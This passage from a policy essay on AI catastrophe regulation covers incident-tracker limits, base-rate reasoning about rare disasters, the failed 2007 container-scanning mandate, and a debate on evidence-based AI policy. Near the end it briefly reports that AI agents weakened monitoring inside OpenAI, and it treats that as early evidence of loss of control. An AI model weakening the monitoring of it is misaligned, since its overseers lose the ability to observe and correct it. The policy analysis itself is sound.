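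Reports of AI incidents rose by about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October the 2025 total had passed that of 2024, according to TIME. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classes most of the recent incidents of deliberate misuse as fraud, scams or targeted attacks and very few as cyberattacks. Someone who judged risks by these reports would want Congress to address voice-cloning scams before engineered viruses.

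But the records depend on what reporters notice and editors collect. Atherton warns against reading the groups as frequencies. For example, fake election videos in Kosovo during the same three months led him to search for older local cases, and Kosovo then accounted for a large cluster of entries. Severity is also hard to judge. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test on ten incidents in which two reviewers working separately reached only "fair" agreement on how serious the harms were.

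Incident records are useful for harms that happen often, but they provide very little evidence about rare disasters. This is their main limitation, and more careful collection would not fix it. No country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by accident or because of a false warning in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, 80 years without such a launch would still happen about 45 percent of the time. Even at 3.7 percent a year, it would happen about one time in 20. The lack of such a launch is therefore reason to doubt very high estimates, but it cannot show whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. For AI agents and engineered viruses, the relevant history is only a few years long and rules out even less.

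### The law that required a scan of every container

None of the federal bills that forbid or test for an AI disaster has become law, so their results are unknown. A 2007 law built around one feared disaster has a longer record. It required every shipping container bound for the United States to be scanned at a foreign port before loading, with imaging equipment and radiation detectors, for fear that terrorists would hide a nuclear bomb in one of the millions of containers that arrive each year. When the government missed the deadline, one supporter said it "could be missing the bomb", according to Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014*. Markey, then a member of the House, was a leading advocate of the mandate.

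Congress had passed a more cautious version in 2006, which called for full scanning only after the homeland security secretary had found that the equipment worked, according to the notes in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). The equipment also had to produce few false alarms, work overseas and not seriously slow trade. The 2007 act replaced these conditions with a deadline of July 1, 2012, but let the secretary postpone it two years at a time on grounds similar to the 2006 conditions.

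The secretary used that power to postpone the deadline in 2012, 2014 and 2016. The Department of Homeland Security had resisted the mandate from the start, partly because it would have to operate in hundreds of foreign ports where the United States has no legal authority. By late 2009, a congressional report accepted that scanning everything was not feasible for the time being, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Emptywheel's *DHS Doesn't Want to Scan Shipping Containers* (2009), a critical blog post, recounts that the Government Accountability Office found the department had not properly studied whether the goal was achievable.

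The government also canceled a new generation of radiation detectors in 2012 because they never worked well enough, according to *Johnson latest DHS secretary to waive 100 percent cargo screening mandate*. The article also reports a former secretary's testimony that full scanning could cost more than $12 billion. Other estimates ran from $200 million to $16 billion, so Congress had imposed the mandate without a reliable estimate of its cost. At a later Senate hearing reported by SecurityInfoWatch, Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma complained that the government had spent $2.1 billion on cargo programs and a mandate that officials said they would never meet. Only two to four percent of containers were being scanned.

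Expected harm helps explain why this mandate fared worse than a launch ban probably would. Suppose full scanning cost $12 billion over ten years, would stop half of all attempts, and a bomb in a port would do $1 trillion in damage. The last two figures are invented. Scanning would then pay for itself only if the yearly chance of an attempt was above about 1 in 400. That threshold is far higher than 1 in 117 million, although the launch ban example also assumed a much deadlier disaster. The mandate also covered only shipping containers, so smugglers who knew that every container was scanned could send the bomb by private boat.

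The fear can't be dismissed as foolish, and the absence of an attack since 2007 doesn't show whether the mandate was right or wrong. But the mandate does illustrate the risk of turning a frightening story into an absolute duty without first finding out whether anyone can perform it. Officials repeatedly postponed the duty, and Congress neither enforced nor repealed it. In 2018, Congress ordered reviews of scanning technology at least every five years until full scanning begins.

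Meanwhile, officials relied on the less dramatic part of the same law, which requires them to check information about every container and scan or search those they identify as risky. This directs effort to where evidence suggests danger, but it depends on officials recognizing a dangerous shipment from its paperwork.

The launch ban would avoid most of these problems, because it would only forbid something the government is not doing. Bills that require AI companies to pass tests are closer to the container law. If CAISI had to certify a model as safe against a danger that nobody knew how to test for, companies would probably press for waivers too.

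### Acting on risks that nobody can measure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject calculations like the ones above as a basis for policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is about forecasts of human extinction, but most of the argument applies to any AI disaster without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither past cases nor a reliable theory to calculate from, so their estimates are guesses that vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records.

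A good track record would not settle who is right about rare disasters, because a forecaster who greatly exaggerates their probability could still have an excellent record on ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring method, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 100 million forecasts.

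The break-even calculation partly answers this objection. Supporters of a launch ban do not need to know the chance of an autonomous launch, only whether it exceeds a very low figure. But if the imagined harm is large enough, any inexpensive law against it will pass this test, however fanciful the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor liken such reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The launch ban has better support, because Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system and two American scholars proposed something similar. That evidence bears only on whether someone might build such a system, which is the first step in the chain.

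Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Screening synthetic DNA orders and giving a president more time to check a warning both do well by this standard, since each also helps against dangers that do not involve AI. The launch ban is roughly neutral if the danger is negligible, because it would then have neither benefits nor drawbacks. Compulsory container scanning fails the standard badly. A reader replied under the essay that a policy should also be good on balance if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair addition, and it favors emergency powers that a government can leave unused.

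Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because new and hard-to-measure harms produce less evidence than familiar ones. Companies may also control much of the evidence. Tobacco firms in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies around 1990 called for more proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document, report and study AI risks.

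Both essays can support such rules, because information is useful whether the risk turns out to be large or small. They disagree about burdensome restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom must first justify the risk estimate behind the limit. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that waiting is also a choice, one that harms people and benefits the companies.

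Which argument is stronger for a given bill depends largely on whether the danger appears on a small scale first. Loss of control does, since agents weakened monitoring inside OpenAI before any agent had caused a catastrophe. Congress can therefore learn a lot by requiring reports, as the FRONTIER Act would and S. 2938 would not. An engineered epidemic might give no such warning, though laboratory trials can measure part of the danger in advance. For both risks, the case for rules that produce evidence is strong even if the probabilities are guesses.

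A mistaken nuclear launch cannot happen on a small scale, but false warnings can, and Congress learned more about the danger from the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 than from any film. Senators learned the details because their own committee investigated. A standing requirement to report every serious false alarm involving AI to Congress would produce that kind of evidence regularly. The repository of failures in the Senate committee's 2026 defense bill might not be enough, because it is part of a package on autonomous weapons and military AI and may not cover nuclear warning software.
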